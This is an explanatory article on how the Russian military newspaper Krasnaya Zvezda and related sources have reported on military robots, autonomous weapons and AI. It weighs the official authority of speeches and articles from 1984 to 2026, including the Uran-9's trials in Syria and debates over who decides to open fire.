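# Krasnaya Zvezda, the Russian military newspaper, on robots, autonomous weapons and AI

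## What is Krasnaya Zvezda, and how official is what it prints?

Krasnaya Zvezda (Russian for "Red Star") is the central newspaper of the Russian armed forces, and before that was the central newspaper of the Soviet armed forces. It comes out three times a week and carries speeches by military leaders, interviews with commanders, articles by serving officers and news from units. People outside Russia know it best for a January 1976 headline in which its writer Yuri Gavrilov called Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the British opposition, the "Iron Lady". Russian officers also write in it about automation, military robots and artificial intelligence (AI). How much these articles reveal about official policy depends on who controls the paper and whose views they present.

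### Origin and readers

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided on 29 November 1923 to found the paper as the organ of the People's Commissariat for Military and Naval Affairs, the forerunner of the defence ministry. The first issue appeared on 1 January 1924, according to the stamp issuer Marka's notice of a stamp for the paper's centenary. In that issue, Vladimir Antonov-Ovseenko, one of the founders, told readers that the paper had to become "a lab for military ideas". The Presidential Library, which quotes this address in *"The Red Star" newspaper first number issued*, says the paper spent its early years explaining the military reform of 1924–25 to the troops. The paper has since continued both to pass on the leadership's decisions and to give officers a place to argue.

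During the Second World War, Krasnaya Zvezda's audience spread well beyond the army. The novelists Vasily Grossman, Mikhail Sholokhov and Konstantin Simonov wrote for it, and 17 of its correspondents died on assignment. Its readership is narrower today. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, found in *How Russia's Military Makes Its Own Headlines* that the readers of the military's periodicals are mostly officers and, to a lesser extent, civilian experts. It put the paper's print run in 2019 at 27,600 copies. Marka gave a figure of 65,440 at the paper's centenary in 2024.

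Print runs are a poor guide to demand, though. In 2017 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered that every unit's "information and leisure room" receive a basic set of publications headed by Krasnaya Zvezda, and the ministry raised the paper's run from 19,000 to 24,000 to fill the order. This comes from Smagin, Smagin and Kostyuchenko's *Information Support of the Activities of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation* (2023), a textbook for students at a military training centre in St Petersburg. The textbook also gives the fullest account of who runs the paper.

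### Who controls it

The defence ministry publishes Krasnaya Zvezda and has moved it several times between its own departments. According to Smagin and colleagues, the ministry's press service took over the role of founder in June 1997. In 2000 the paper went to the directorate responsible for the political education and morale of the troops. In March 2017 it came under the Department of Information and Mass Communications, the successor to the old press service, along with every other print title the ministry had founded. On 1 January 2018 a state institution, the Krasnaya Zvezda Editorial and Publishing Centre of the Ministry of Defence, took over publishing all of them.

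Krasnaya Zvezda is still, for practical purposes, the Defence Ministry's official paper. Its new publisher belongs to the ministry and bears its name. The change of publisher came with a new label, which has caused some confusion because it can make it look as if the ministry gave the paper up. Marka calls the paper a "press organ of the Armed Forces" from 10 January 2018, and the masthead now reads "Newspaper of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation". East View's *Krasnaia Zvezda Digital Archive* (2024), a vendor's description of the back issues, still calls it the ministry's official paper.

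According to the textbook, the ministry put its press officers and print titles under one command to centralise "a single information policy". The book compares this kind of work to public relations, and the principles it lists include accuracy in what the ministry tells the media and "the dominance of positive information about the armed forces". The second principle matters when reading any article on a new weapon.

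### What it prints, and with what authority

The ministry controls Krasnaya Zvezda, but that doesn't make every article policy. The standard for what counts as official policy is doctrine, the approved view of how the armed forces are to be built and used. The *Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2014) describes itself in its first paragraph as a system of views "officially adopted in the state" on armed defence and the preparation for it. A general may hold an opinion for years, and publish it, without the state adopting it, and publication in Krasnaya Zvezda doesn't make it doctrine.

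Speeches by ministers and chiefs of the General Staff (the body that plans and directs military operations) come closest to stating an official position, because of who gives them. From 1971 a special office prepared or checked the Soviet defence minister's speeches and press publications. A directive of March 1999 allowed only the minister and the head of the press service to give the media the ministry's official position, unless the minister instructed another official to do so. The full text of a speech is therefore strong evidence of what the ministry wanted people to hear. Often, though, the paper prints a reporter's account with long quotations instead of the full text. Aleksandr Tikhonov wrote one for the front page of 10 January 2024, about a conference call Shoigu had held with the military leadership the day before. Shoigu promised to keep equipping the army and navy with the most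 modern weapons, "including those based on artificial intelligence technologies and new physical principles". His promise is an official statement of direction, but it doesn't specify a weapon, a date or what a human operator would still decide.

An interview carries the authority of the interviewee's post. In the same issue, Yuliya Kozak interviewed the navy's commander-in-chief, Admiral Nikolai Yevmenov, about the development of the fleet, and he could speak for his service on that subject. His word would have counted for much less on the army's robots. Some interviews also go beyond existing policy, such as the one Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov gave in 1984 as chief of the General Staff, which analysts still cite.

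Signed articles by officers are the hardest to weigh, since some explain a decision and others lobby for one. Major General Yu. Kruchkov, a professor and doctor of technical sciences, was clearly lobbying in "The Commander at the Computer's Keyboard", an article of 24 January 1985 on computers in command. An English version appears in *USSR Report: Military Affairs* (1985), published by the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a US government office that translated the foreign press. Kruchkov reported "definite successes" in artificial intelligence, by which he meant tools that extend a person's intellect, not "phenomenal robots capable of replacing people". He also described foreign work on an electronic consultant for commanders, which its developers expected to take over part of the creative work of reaching a decision. Kruchkov himself insisted that computer models of combat only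 help a commander, who keeps the right to decide and bears the whole responsibility. He wrote "in our opinion" when making his proposals, which included regular computer seminars for officers at the major military schools. The article shows what a well-placed specialist could advocate in print in 1985, but it is not evidence that the Soviet army had adopted any of it.

News from units and institutes, such as a February 2024 report on ground robots, is good evidence that an exercise or trial took place but weak evidence of how well it went. The front pages of 26 October 2022 and 10 January 2024 together carry six short items on exercises. Warships fire at a drone and at uncrewed boats, air-defence crews track more than twenty targets, and interceptor pilots practise landings in the cold. None of the items mentions a miss or a breakdown. Two issues are far too few to establish a pattern, and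 the October 2022 issue, which leads with Vladimir Mokhov's report on a meeting with President Vladimir Putin, does include Putin's complaint that a new council for supplying the forces had not yet set its targets.

### Criticism in the Soviet paper

In the 1980s the paper's own reporters criticized the military, sometimes scathingly. On 6 March 1985 Major A. Oliynik described a visit to an airborne unit that had missed its training goals four years in a row. The firing test he came to watch began three hours late. One combat vehicle stood on the firing line, the crew of another were looking for a fault, and a third had never reached the range. Captain L. Funikov and Senior Lieutenant S. Pikkaraynen failed to hit a single target. At a second range an officer blamed the poor scores on faulty pop-up targets, but an inspector had them checked and ruled that out. More than half of the unit's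 scheduled firings from combat vehicles that winter had not taken place.

Oliynik named a dozen or so officers but called their unit only "a certain airborne unit". A front-page editorial of 17 January 1985 went further and identified the unit it criticised, the air defence missile battalion of Major M. Kopin in the Far Eastern Military District. The battalion had received a low mark in a live-fire exercise, and the editorial explained that some of its specialists did not know their own weapons. Both pieces are in the May 1985 issue of the JPRS translations. An earlier issue, JPRS's *USSR Report: Military Affairs* of September 1984, lists Krasnaya Zvezda items from that June on badly prepared tank exercises, inadequate bombing ranges, the management of an officer school and the cover-up of technical faults. JPRS chose what to translate and wrote the English headlines itself, so the list can't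 show how much of the paper such criticism took up.

The frankness had limits. Oliynik conceded that the airborne unit lacked proper facilities but put the main blame on "the officers' attitudes towards their entrusted duties". The editorial opened by crediting the party and the government with giving the forces everything necessary, which left only the men to blame. Reporters could write that soldiers handled a weapon badly, but neither piece addresses whether the weapon was any good or whether the army was right to buy it. Those are the questions that matter for judging what the paper prints about new technology.

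### An article that foreigners read as policy

On 7 August 2020 Krasnaya Zvezda ran an article on nuclear deterrence by two officers of the General Staff, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin. They argued that Russia would be unable to tell whether an incoming ballistic missile carried a nuclear or conventional warhead. In the English version carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, they wrote, "Any attacking missile will be perceived as carrying a nuclear warhead".

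The news agency AP reported this as a warning from the Russian military as a whole to the United States, which was developing long-range non-nuclear weapons. Its story, *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020), calls Krasnaya Zvezda the "official military newspaper". CSDS, a US Air Force centre for the study of deterrence, circulated the story in its digest. A commentary in The National Interest, an American foreign-policy magazine, went further and said Moscow had decided to treat all incoming missiles as nuclear.

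They had grounds for taking the article seriously. The officers who wrote it worked for the body that plans Russia's military operations, and the ministry's own paper printed it. The article also explained existing policy, since Putin had signed the decree *On the Fundamentals of State Policy in the Area of Nuclear Deterrence* (2020) two months earlier. AP noted that the decree already envisaged nuclear use in response to what could be a conventional strike on critical government or military sites.

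Even so, the headlines were stronger than the text. According to Daily Sabah's quotation, news of a launch would go automatically to the country's leaders, "which will determine the scope of retaliatory action". Only the passing on of information is automatic, and the leadership still decides the response. AP's summary, in which any such missile "warrants a nuclear retaliation", makes the reply sound more fixed than the officers did. The policy itself was in the decree, and the article by Sterlin and Khryapin was never in force. Putin changed the policy by another decree on 19 November 2024, whose English translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), comes from the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College.

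### The theory journal and the television channel

Officers who want to argue at length write for Voennaya Mysl ("Military Thought"), the ministry's monthly journal of military theory. Wikipedia's *Military Thought* gives the journal's 2018 circulation as 1,580 copies and its publisher as Red Star, so the journal differs from the newspaper in purpose, not ownership. Its contributors debate ideas that may never become doctrine. An article there on autonomous weapons shows that officers are discussing them, while a minister's speech in Krasnaya Zvezda shows what the leadership is willing to announce.

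The ministry also has a television channel, Zvezda ("Star"), for the general public. Riddle reports that 2.5% of viewers in the larger Russian cities watched it in one week of June 2019, which put it 13th of 32 channels, and that its biggest draws were war films and Soviet-era serials. Most of its funding comes from state subsidies and ministry contracts. In November 2017 its website ran an article suggesting that Czechs should be grateful for the Soviet invasion of 1968. After Prague protested, the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, said that the article did not reflect Russia's official position. The government could disown an officer's article in Krasnaya Zvezda in the same way.

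### Robotic complexes and degrees of autonomy

Russian military writers usually say "robotic complex" (*robototekhnicheskii kompleks*, or RTK) rather than simply "robot". The term means an unmanned vehicle, aircraft or boat together with the operator's console and the radio link between them. It is easy to misread because it applies whether or not the machine can act without an operator.

A small tracked vehicle with a machine gun is, in its simplest form, remote-controlled. A soldier watches through its cameras, steers it and pulls the trigger, and the vehicle is useless if the enemy jams the radio link. It is semi-autonomous if software does some of the work, such as following a route or keeping the gun trained on a target the soldier has picked, while a person still decides whether to shoot. An autonomous machine carries out its whole task after someone switches it on. If that task includes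 selecting and attacking targets without a further human decision, the machine is an autonomous weapon.

A machine that is autonomous in one function may not be autonomous in others. A vehicle may cross a minefield on its own but need a soldier to fire every shot, or it may be steered by a soldier while its gun picks its own targets. Human control, the requirement that a person decides on the use of force or can stop it, applies to the shooting, not the driving. The term "artificial intelligence" is even less precise. It can describe the software that picks a target or, as Kruchkov used it in 1985, an aid to human thinking. So if a reporter writes that a robotic complex "with artificial intelligence" destroyed its targets on a firing range, readers still need to be told the main point, which is who or what chose those targets.

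## What has the newspaper reported about robots, autonomous weapons and AI?

Krasnaya Zvezda published senior officers' views on automated weapons in the last decade of the Cold War and still does. Most of the texts that translators, news agencies and foreign analysts have passed on date from 1984–85 or from 2019 onwards. The gap between those periods reflects what outsiders chose to copy. Finding out when the paper wrote more or less about the subject would require a count from its own issues. Most of these texts are about machines that find targets, transmit information or replace soldiers in dangerous places. None of them describes a Russian weapon in service that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

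### Ogarkov and the reconnaissance-strike complex

On 9 May 1984, Victory Day, the paper published an interview with Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, under the title "The Defence of Socialism: The Experience of History and the Present Day". Ogarkov argued that both superpowers had so many nuclear weapons that whichever was attacked first would always have enough left for a devastating reply, so building more brought little advantage.

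Conventional weapons, by contrast, were changing quickly. Ogarkov named automated reconnaissance-strike complexes, accurate long-range weapons that home in on a target at the end of their flight, unmanned aircraft and new electronic control systems. He expected these to make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. Because of the new weapons' range, fighting could spread at once across a whole country instead of staying near its borders.

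A reconnaissance-strike complex links sensors, automated command and long-range precision weapons into one system. For example, a radar aircraft might detect a tank column far behind the front and send its position to a command post, where computers compare the report with others, rank the targets and propose a weapon. Once a commander approves the strike, a missile launches, and the post corrects its course if the column moves. Near the target, the missile homes in by itself or scatters small bombs that carry their own sensors. Linking these parts lets the missile arrive within minutes, probably before the column has moved, instead of an hour later.

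Soviet theorists had already taken this idea before the interview, largely from American projects of the late 1970s, above all Assault Breaker, which paired an airborne radar with missiles for use against massed tanks. The interview added the authority of the head of the General Staff. Ogarkov was telling officers, in the ministry's own paper, that such weapons would arrive very soon and that ignoring them would be a serious mistake.

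Most of the automation in such a system sorts information for a person, who then decides. The last stage is harder to classify because a person chooses the area to attack, but a small bomb searches that area and selects the individual tank. Ogarkov's passage on the new weapons covers their range, accuracy and power, but not how their targets are selected.

Ogarkov had dealt with robots separately, as chief editor of the 1983 *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary*. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, quotes the dictionary's definition of a robot as an automatic machine with sensors that can act purposefully as its situation changes and take over some or all of a human operator's functions. The dictionary recommended robots for places that are hard for people to reach or harmful to them, and listed the industrial manipulator, the mechanical arm of a factory line, as the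 most common kind. So a year before the interview, the Soviet military had a definition of a robot broad enough to cover an autonomous weapon. But the automation Ogarkov was pressing for in 1984 was a network of sensors, computers and missiles that did not include robot soldiers.

The Soviet leadership removed Ogarkov from his post that September, but he went on publishing. The CIA's *Marshal Ogarkov Writes on Victory Anniversary* (1984), dated 21 November, translates an article he wrote for another Soviet military periodical, and he argued the same case more forcefully in a 1985 book. The interview is therefore good evidence of what the chief of the General Staff wanted, but not of what the party leaders had agreed to fund. General Kruchkov's article of January 1985 addressed one part of the problem, the command post.

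### Two speeches from 2019

On 4 March 2019, Krasnaya Zvezda published a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, under the title "Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy". He had given it two days earlier at the annual meeting of the Academy of Military Sciences. The speech was mainly about a strategy of "active defence" against the United States and its allies and the lessons of the war in Syria. Gerasimov also listed digital technology, robotisation, unmanned systems and electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving an enemy's electronics) among the subjects that military science had to work on.

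Gerasimov was giving researchers their agenda. MEMRI, a US institute that translates foreign media, describes the meeting as a platform where military experts exchange views, and says its results essentially set the future direction of military science. An instruction to study robotisation does not commit the military to buying robots, and it sets no rule on what they may shoot at. Foreign readers still paid close attention, and the NATO Defense College published a review within the month, *General Gerasimov on the Vectors of the Development of Military Strategy* (Johnson, 2019).

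Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application* (2019) cites a second Krasnaya Zvezda text from that year, dated 19 June, for remarks by the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. In the sentence it quotes, Shoigu promised the army and navy a "completely new, unparalleled weapon based on hyper-sound technology and laser energy", meaning missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and lasers. Shoigu did not mention AI in that sentence, and neither weapon depends on it, so the text is less relevant here than its citation suggests.

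The Eurasia Daily Monitor article took its information about robots from other outlets. It described Marker, an experimental vehicle with two anti-tank missiles and a Kalashnikov rifle that can take targeting information from the sight on a soldier's weapon, and Mars, a robotic truck for carrying cargo and evacuating the wounded. The article then cautiously connected Shoigu's remarks to robots, writing that the advances "appear to include" a long-term plan for AI and citing the ministry's website for this. Shoigu promised AI-based weapons in January 2024, and the Krasnaya Zvezda reference is not evidence that he was doing so in June 2019.

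### AI as an aid to commanders

Krasnaya Zvezda's *The Army-2020 Forum* (28 August 2020), by its journalists Viktor Khudoleev, Aleksandr Aleksandrov and Vladimir Kuzar, is the fullest of the recent texts. It mainly covers a discussion of military AI held the day before at the Army-2020 arms exhibition. The Joint Staff of the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led military alliance, reposted the full article, probably because it ends with a round table on equipping the alliance's rapid-reaction force.

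Ruslan Tsalikov, the first deputy defence minister, chaired the discussion. He opened by saying that the purpose of AI was to help people gather, process and pass on data, reach decisions faster and improve the system of command, and "in no case" to replace them. Krasnaya Zvezda added that the military already made wide use of elements of AI, including recognising objects in images ("technical vision", in the newspaper's words), building models, searching for solutions and analysing results. All of these could be used in a reconnaissance-strike complex or in an office, and the journalists did not name a weapon that used any of them.

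Tsalikov's position is close to Kruchkov's of 1985 but carries more official weight. Tsalikov named faster decisions as one of the benefits. If software finds the target, ranks it and recommends a weapon, and the officer has a few seconds to agree, the software has not replaced the officer, but the officer's judgement may not count for much. The article does not report any discussion of how long a person would need to check the machine's advice, or of whether a weapon could fire without approval.

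The two officials in the article differed somewhat on how advanced the military was. Tsalikov said that the ministry was "in the vanguard" of technical development, judging by the technologies it was using. His example was the National Defence Management Centre, the ministry's command centre in Moscow, which he presented as a model for running any branch of government. Major General Andrei Goncharov, who headed the ministry's directorate for advanced research, by contrast called for transferring AI from the civilian sphere to the military. He said his ministry was working with the Ministry of Science and Higher Education on access to the results of AI research.

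Goncharov proposed that the two ministries set up a shared database of advanced technologies. He also suggested that the defence ministry might publish a collection, similar to a white paper, of unclassified problems it wanted help with. Inventors could submit projects, a commission would assess them, and those it approved could go for trials at Era, the ministry's research campus on the Black Sea. Goncharov did not say that the military was behind, but his plan makes more sense if the useful work, at least in AI, was being done elsewhere, since an organisation that led the country in AI would have less need of such a plan.

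The report's list for the exhibition's firing display at the Alabino range consists of crewed armoured vehicles and a flamethrower team. At the Ashuluk range in southern Russia, air-defence crews faced 21 targets imitating drones, missiles and other threats. Major General Sergei Babakov, who commanded the air force's anti-aircraft missile forces, said the exercise drew on Syria, where strike drones might arrive before the main attack. In the evening, pilots wearing virtual-reality headsets used joysticks to race drones at up to 150 km/h, and Russians took every place on the podium. The report does not connect the air-defence exercise or the drone racing with the AI discussed at the round table.

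### The Omsk robots

In February 2024 the paper reported that the Omsk Armour Engineering Institute, a military school that trains engineers for the army's vehicles, had developed a pair of combat robots, one on tracks and one on wheels. The report is best known through a summary by the state news agency TASS, *Prospective ground robots to get AI, technical vision* (9 February), which quotes four sentences from it.

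According to the summary, the robots had already been through trials at a range in the Moscow region, but the improvements were still to come. After the trials, someone whom the quotation does not identify decided to send the robots to Era for an upgrade. By this account, the campus that Goncharov had offered inventors in 2020 was to do the sort of work he had described. The institute planned to add technical vision and "artificial intelligence elements", and engineers would improve the quality and stability of the robots' communications and their resistance to electronic warfare. TASS does not name the robots or specify any weapons, operating range, trial scores or date for the improved version. Its headline, in which the robots are "to get" AI, is fair if readers notice that it refers to the future.

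Engineers tested the robots and then decided to work on the radio link, probably because the trials had exposed a weakness or had at least failed to show that the link would hold up in battle. TASS does not report that any robot lost contact or was jammed. The link may have worked well on the range, and the engineers may simply have wanted a better one for Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily. Either way, the developers did not think the link their robots depended on in early 2024 was good enough.

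A ground robot can lose its link to the operator even without jamming, because its antenna is close to the ground and a hill or a row of houses can block the signal. Thomas reports that two Russian specialists, P. A. Dulnev and V. V. Korablin, wrote in a military journal in 2019 that only a human, acting by remote control, was then trusted to decide to open fire. A robot working under that rule can't shoot once it loses the link. In 2020 Dulnev and other colleagues listed dangers other than jamming: viruses, malicious software planted before a mission, and false commands, including an order to self-destruct.

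Engineers can deal with a bad link by strengthening it, for instance with radios that change frequency or with a cable, or by giving the robot enough software to manage for a while without it. The Omsk plans include both a better link and machine vision, but TASS quotes nothing that connects the two. Machine vision software searches camera images for shapes it has learned to recognise. If it recognises ditches and trees, the robot can continue along its route or turn back when the link fails. If it recognises vehicles and soldiers, the robot can suggest targets to the operator or attack them without the operator. Only that last use would make it an autonomous weapon. The quoted sentences are consistent with any of these uses, so it is unclear whether a person or the robot would decide to fire.

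One sentence in the summary says, in TASS's English, that "they" will replace humans in combat and "engage the robots in conditions incompatible with human capabilities". This is probably the standard description of what military robots are for, applied to these two. In 2017 A. Kalistratov used very similar wording in the Russian military magazine Armeyskiy Sbornik ("Army Journal"), in a definition quoted by Thomas. He defined a military robot as an automated device that replaces a human in hostilities, either to preserve life or to work in conditions beyond human capabilities. On this reading, "engage" means "use", not "attack". In its own subheading, TASS instead takes "they" to mean the AI elements, which would suggest software taking over from soldiers.

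That also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Tsalikov's earlier statement that AI must not replace people. He was talking about data and command, while the Omsk report was about who has to be on the battlefield, where a remote-controlled robot replaces a soldier even if it has no AI.

The fate of the two machines is unclear. In October 2026 the state broadcaster Vesti reported that airborne troops had landed robots called Omich-2 and Kuryer ("Courier") by air for the first time, in an exercise named Centre-2026. An *omich* is a person from Omsk, but the name is weak evidence that the robot came from the institute.

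### Sensors and tanks in 2026

Krasnaya Zvezda's articles on AI from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find outside its own website. The exception is an interview with Colonel General Andrei Mordvichev, commander-in-chief of the Ground Forces, which Russian news outlets quoted widely on 1 October 2026. That day is the Ground Forces' annual holiday, when a commander can be expected to emphasize progress.

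RT's *AI Technologies Are Being Introduced into Russian Reconnaissance Devices* (2026) contains the remark that comes closest to autonomy. Mordvichev said that work was under way to add machine vision and AI to reconnaissance instruments so that they could detect and recognise enemy objects, including small drones, "without the participation of an operator". The instruments would send their findings to a "single information space", a shared picture of the battlefield that would let commanders follow changes more fully and quickly.

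Mordvichev was describing a sensor that would free the operator from watching the screen and identifying what is on it. In the words RT quotes, he did not say that it would fire or order anyone else to. Without the first half of the sentence, his remark could easily be mistaken for one about killer robots. Such a sensor would be useful because a small drone is hard to see and a tired soldier will miss it.

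The sensor is still relevant to the use of force because recognising a target and reporting it to a shared network is the first part of the job that Ogarkov described in 1984. How much human control remains depends on whether a person looks at the image before a gun or missile battery acts on the report, and whether that person has time to disagree. If the software mistakes a civilian van for a military truck, the error may spread to everyone who uses the shared picture. RT's report does not cover any of this or give figures for how often the instruments are right.

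Mordvichev's other remarks on AI were about tanks. According to Life.ru's *From AI to Automation* (2026), he said that Russia would develop families of new-generation tanks able to work in different terrains and climates, and would change the structure of its tank units. The future tanks were expected to be highly automated and to have automated fire-control systems with elements of AI. These systems measure the distance to a target, work out where to aim and keep the gun pointing there, and tanks have used computers for this for decades. AI might help a crew notice a target sooner or track it through smoke, in which case the gunner could still fire every shot, or it might also choose the target. The phrase "elements of artificial intelligence", which Krasnaya Zvezda also used about the Omsk robots, could describe either use.

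Mordvichev said that work on the reconnaissance instruments was already going on, while the tanks were still only an intention. Life.ru gives no model, manufacturer or date for the tanks. Its editors made the picture of a tank above the story with ChatGPT, and labelled it as such, so it isn't evidence of what the tanks will look like.

Neither outlet's account of these remarks mentions the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that Russia formed during the war in Ukraine to operate drones and other unmanned systems. Mordvichev commands a different part of the armed forces, and his remarks about scouts' instruments and future tanks don't describe that branch's attack drones. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, spoke more directly about drones, but to war correspondents rather than in an interview with the newspaper. The ministry's television channel, Zvezda, reported on 29 June 2026 that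 he had listed three uses of AI in Russian drones: recognising objects, locking on to targets automatically, and navigation.

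## What does the reporting show about Russian doctrine, and how reliable is it?

Krasnaya Zvezda's articles agree fairly well with other Russian sources on what the military wants from robots and AI. They are a poor guide to how well the machines work, and they don't make clear who decides to fire. In 2026 defence officials made statements in other outlets, including one about drones that find and destroy targets by themselves, that were bolder than any known to have appeared in the newspaper.

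### What the robots are for

The newspaper's recent texts give two main reasons for military robots and AI: replacing soldiers in combat, in the Omsk report of February 2024, and making decisions faster, in Tsalikov's remarks in 2020. Attack is less prominent, although Russian specialists writing elsewhere have put it first. In a 2019 article in Voennaya Mysl, P. A. Dulnev and three colleagues listed what the United States wanted from robots, including better awareness for the operator, easier supply and fire support. For Russia, Thomas reports, they considered a robot's most important task to be using its own firepower, and they pointed to five armed models already in development or testing.

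A robot that leads an assault is a strike weapon, but it also spares the soldiers who would have gone first. In 2017 Dulnev described how robots might storm a town, where assault troops suffer their heaviest losses. Drones and light robots would scout and knock out mortars and machine guns, and heavy robots with tank-like armour would then break in under artillery cover. Two military engineers forecast in 2019 that robots would cut casualties by 30–35%. The newspaper's language about replacing people in combat is therefore accurate, but it covers only the more appealing of the robots' two purposes.

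Of the themes in the newspaper's reporting, faster command is the best supported by other evidence. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) studied Russian military writing from 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven basic assumptions about AI. The first was that AI would give commanders a quicker and more reliable picture of the battle and help them make decisions with incomplete information, and the second concerned robots. Some of the writers it cites expected AI to make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, similar to the tenfold increase Ogarkov promised in 1984.

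Puranen and Kukkola warn that these debates don't entirely match what the ministry plans for. Equipment in use is better evidence, and one example is Svod, which Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, described in Kommersant's interview *AI Has Already Become a Factor of Military Superiority* (2026). Svod is a set of linked digital services that show soldiers what is happening in the air, on the radio spectrum and on the ground, and let neighbouring units exchange target data. The ministry tried it in one grouping of forces in 2025, and by September 2026 all six groupings were using it "to one extent or another". Shcherbinin added that Svod gives people information and does not command troops automatically, which is close to what Tsalikov had described six years earlier.

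### Who decides to open fire

Tsalikov's assurance that AI would not replace people did not cover who fires a weapon. The clearest Russian statement on that comes from outside the newspaper. In a 2019 article on choosing weapons for strike robots, published in the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, Dulnev and Korablin wrote that only a human operator was then trusted to open fire. They treated the moment of opening fire as an unsolved problem. The two specialists were describing practice at the time, not a legal limit or a principle for the future.

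In other systems of the period, a person also made the last decision and did little else. Thomas describes Unikum, software that can run ten robots at once. It gives each robot a role, sends it to a good position and searches for targets, while the operator is responsible for the attack. The newspaper Izvestiya wrote in 2020 that a command post could aim the new Msta-SM howitzer remotely, so the crew only had to confirm opening fire. Such an operator has formal control but may know little about the target beyond what the machine shows.

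Some specialists wanted to go further. N. A. Rudianov and V. S. Khrushchev argued in Voennaya Mysl in 2019 that autonomous robots would be harder to jam, need fewer operators and avoid the delay of exchanges between human and machine. According to Thomas, they did not discuss any drawbacks. That year, experts at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute proposed giving robots decision-making software for movement and for the use of their equipment, "including weapons". Thomas concludes that the ministry appeared to support robots that use weapons independently. He may be right, but this was an institute's proposal rather than a ministry decision, and such software could be limited to aiming at targets that a person has already approved.

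In 2018 Izvestiya reported that army engineers would receive a weapon that did not fit the rule at all, an anti-tank mine on a robotic platform. A seismic sensor would activate it, an infrared sensor would detect a vehicle's heat, and the mine would fire. It would have a system for telling friend from foe, but no person would approve each target, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Officers may not have seen it as an exception, because ordinary mines have always worked without an operator.

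Russia has made no international promise to keep a person in charge of firing. Thomas cites a 2018 Moscow Times article saying that Russian decision-makers opposed a ban on "killer robots", and Russian diplomats have also opposed one at the United Nations. They argue that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In December 2023, Russia and three other countries voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, which 152 countries supported. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and did not ban the weapons.

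All of this is consistent. In 2019 Russia's armed ground robots had human operators, and Russia wanted to stay free to change that. Tsalikov's words in the newspaper were not a promise about weapons.

Expert opinion has since shifted towards a smaller role for the operator. In *Battlefield Robotization* (2025), V. M. Burenok, whom Puranen and Kukkola call the leading Russian theorist of military AI, drew lessons from the current fighting. He wrote that the time from spotting a target to checking the result of a strike had shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that people now had a negative effect because they slowed the process down. He wanted fewer people on the battlefield and fewer controlling the robots, with AI analysing the situation and preparing decisions as far as possible. He did not write of AI making the decisions, and his article, like Dulnev's, is not doctrine. Still, his view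 is hard to reconcile with the reassuring tone of 2020, and officers who read only Krasnaya Zvezda's account of Tsalikov's round table would not have expected it.

### The Uran-9 in Syria and in the newspaper

The Uran-9 is a robot the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. We can check official claims about it unusually well because a researcher from the ministry's own institute described its failures in detail. According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), its designers intended operators to control it from up to 3 km away, or up to 6 km for a team of robots. The military then tried it in Syria.

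A. P. Anisimov of the 3rd Central Research Institute presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Operators could control the robot from only 300–500 metres among low buildings, at best a sixth of the intended distance. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The rollers and suspension springs were unreliable. The sensors could identify targets no more than 2 km away, and a device for spotting enemy sights gave false signals. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon had six delays and one complete failure. The robot also had to stop before it could shoot, because nothing kept its gun and sights steady while it moved.

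Anisimov concluded that such robots would not be effective in ordinary combat for 10 to 15 years. He suggested that until then the army might use them once, against fortified positions, with other troops and repair crews nearby. He also listed low autonomy among the general weaknesses of ground robots, which is understandable given the long losses of control.

Officials and friendly newspapers gave a different impression. Shoigu said in 2018 that serial production of combat robots might start that year. In August, four months after the conference, the government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta ran a headline about unmanned weapons that had been through "battle-hardening" in Syria. *Russia's Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (Keller, 2019) reported that the military had formally adopted the Uran-9 by January 2019. However, Bendett noticed that in a publicity video from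 a test range, the robot fired its machine guns while moving but its cannon only when standing still.

Krasnaya Zvezda's best-known piece on the subject is an interview of 1 October 2021 with General Oleg Salyukov, then commander-in-chief of the Ground Forces. It appeared on the Ground Forces' annual holiday, as Mordvichev's did five years later. Foreign readers know it from trade-press summaries. Salyukov said that the Ground Forces would accept the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta, a smaller reconnaissance robot, into service during 2022. The robots would then enter what he called "experimental military service", and the results would help decide how many to buy (Cranny-Evans 2021). Keller's report and Salyukov's timetable can both be right if the ministry approved the design in 2019 but units were to receive it for regular use only in 2022.

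Salyukov also said that the robot had taken part in the Zapad-2021 exercise that September. According to the ministry, as reported in Douro's *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21*, operators controlled it from 1.5 km away and fired its missiles at armoured targets. That is at least three times the distance in Syria but half the original goal, and a radio link is easier to maintain on an exercise range than in a town. Douro's summary gives no figures for hits or lost connections. By then the ministry had received five sets, each with four robots and a command truck.

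The interview showed some caution. Three and a half years after Anisimov's talk, the head of the Ground Forces told officers that the army still had to find out how many of these robots it needed. The summaries don't give the reason. Bendett told Cranny-Evans that the ministry was discussing whether to treat the Uran-9 as fully expendable, much as Anisimov had proposed, and that this was awkward because the machine was so expensive.

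### What the ministry said elsewhere in 2026

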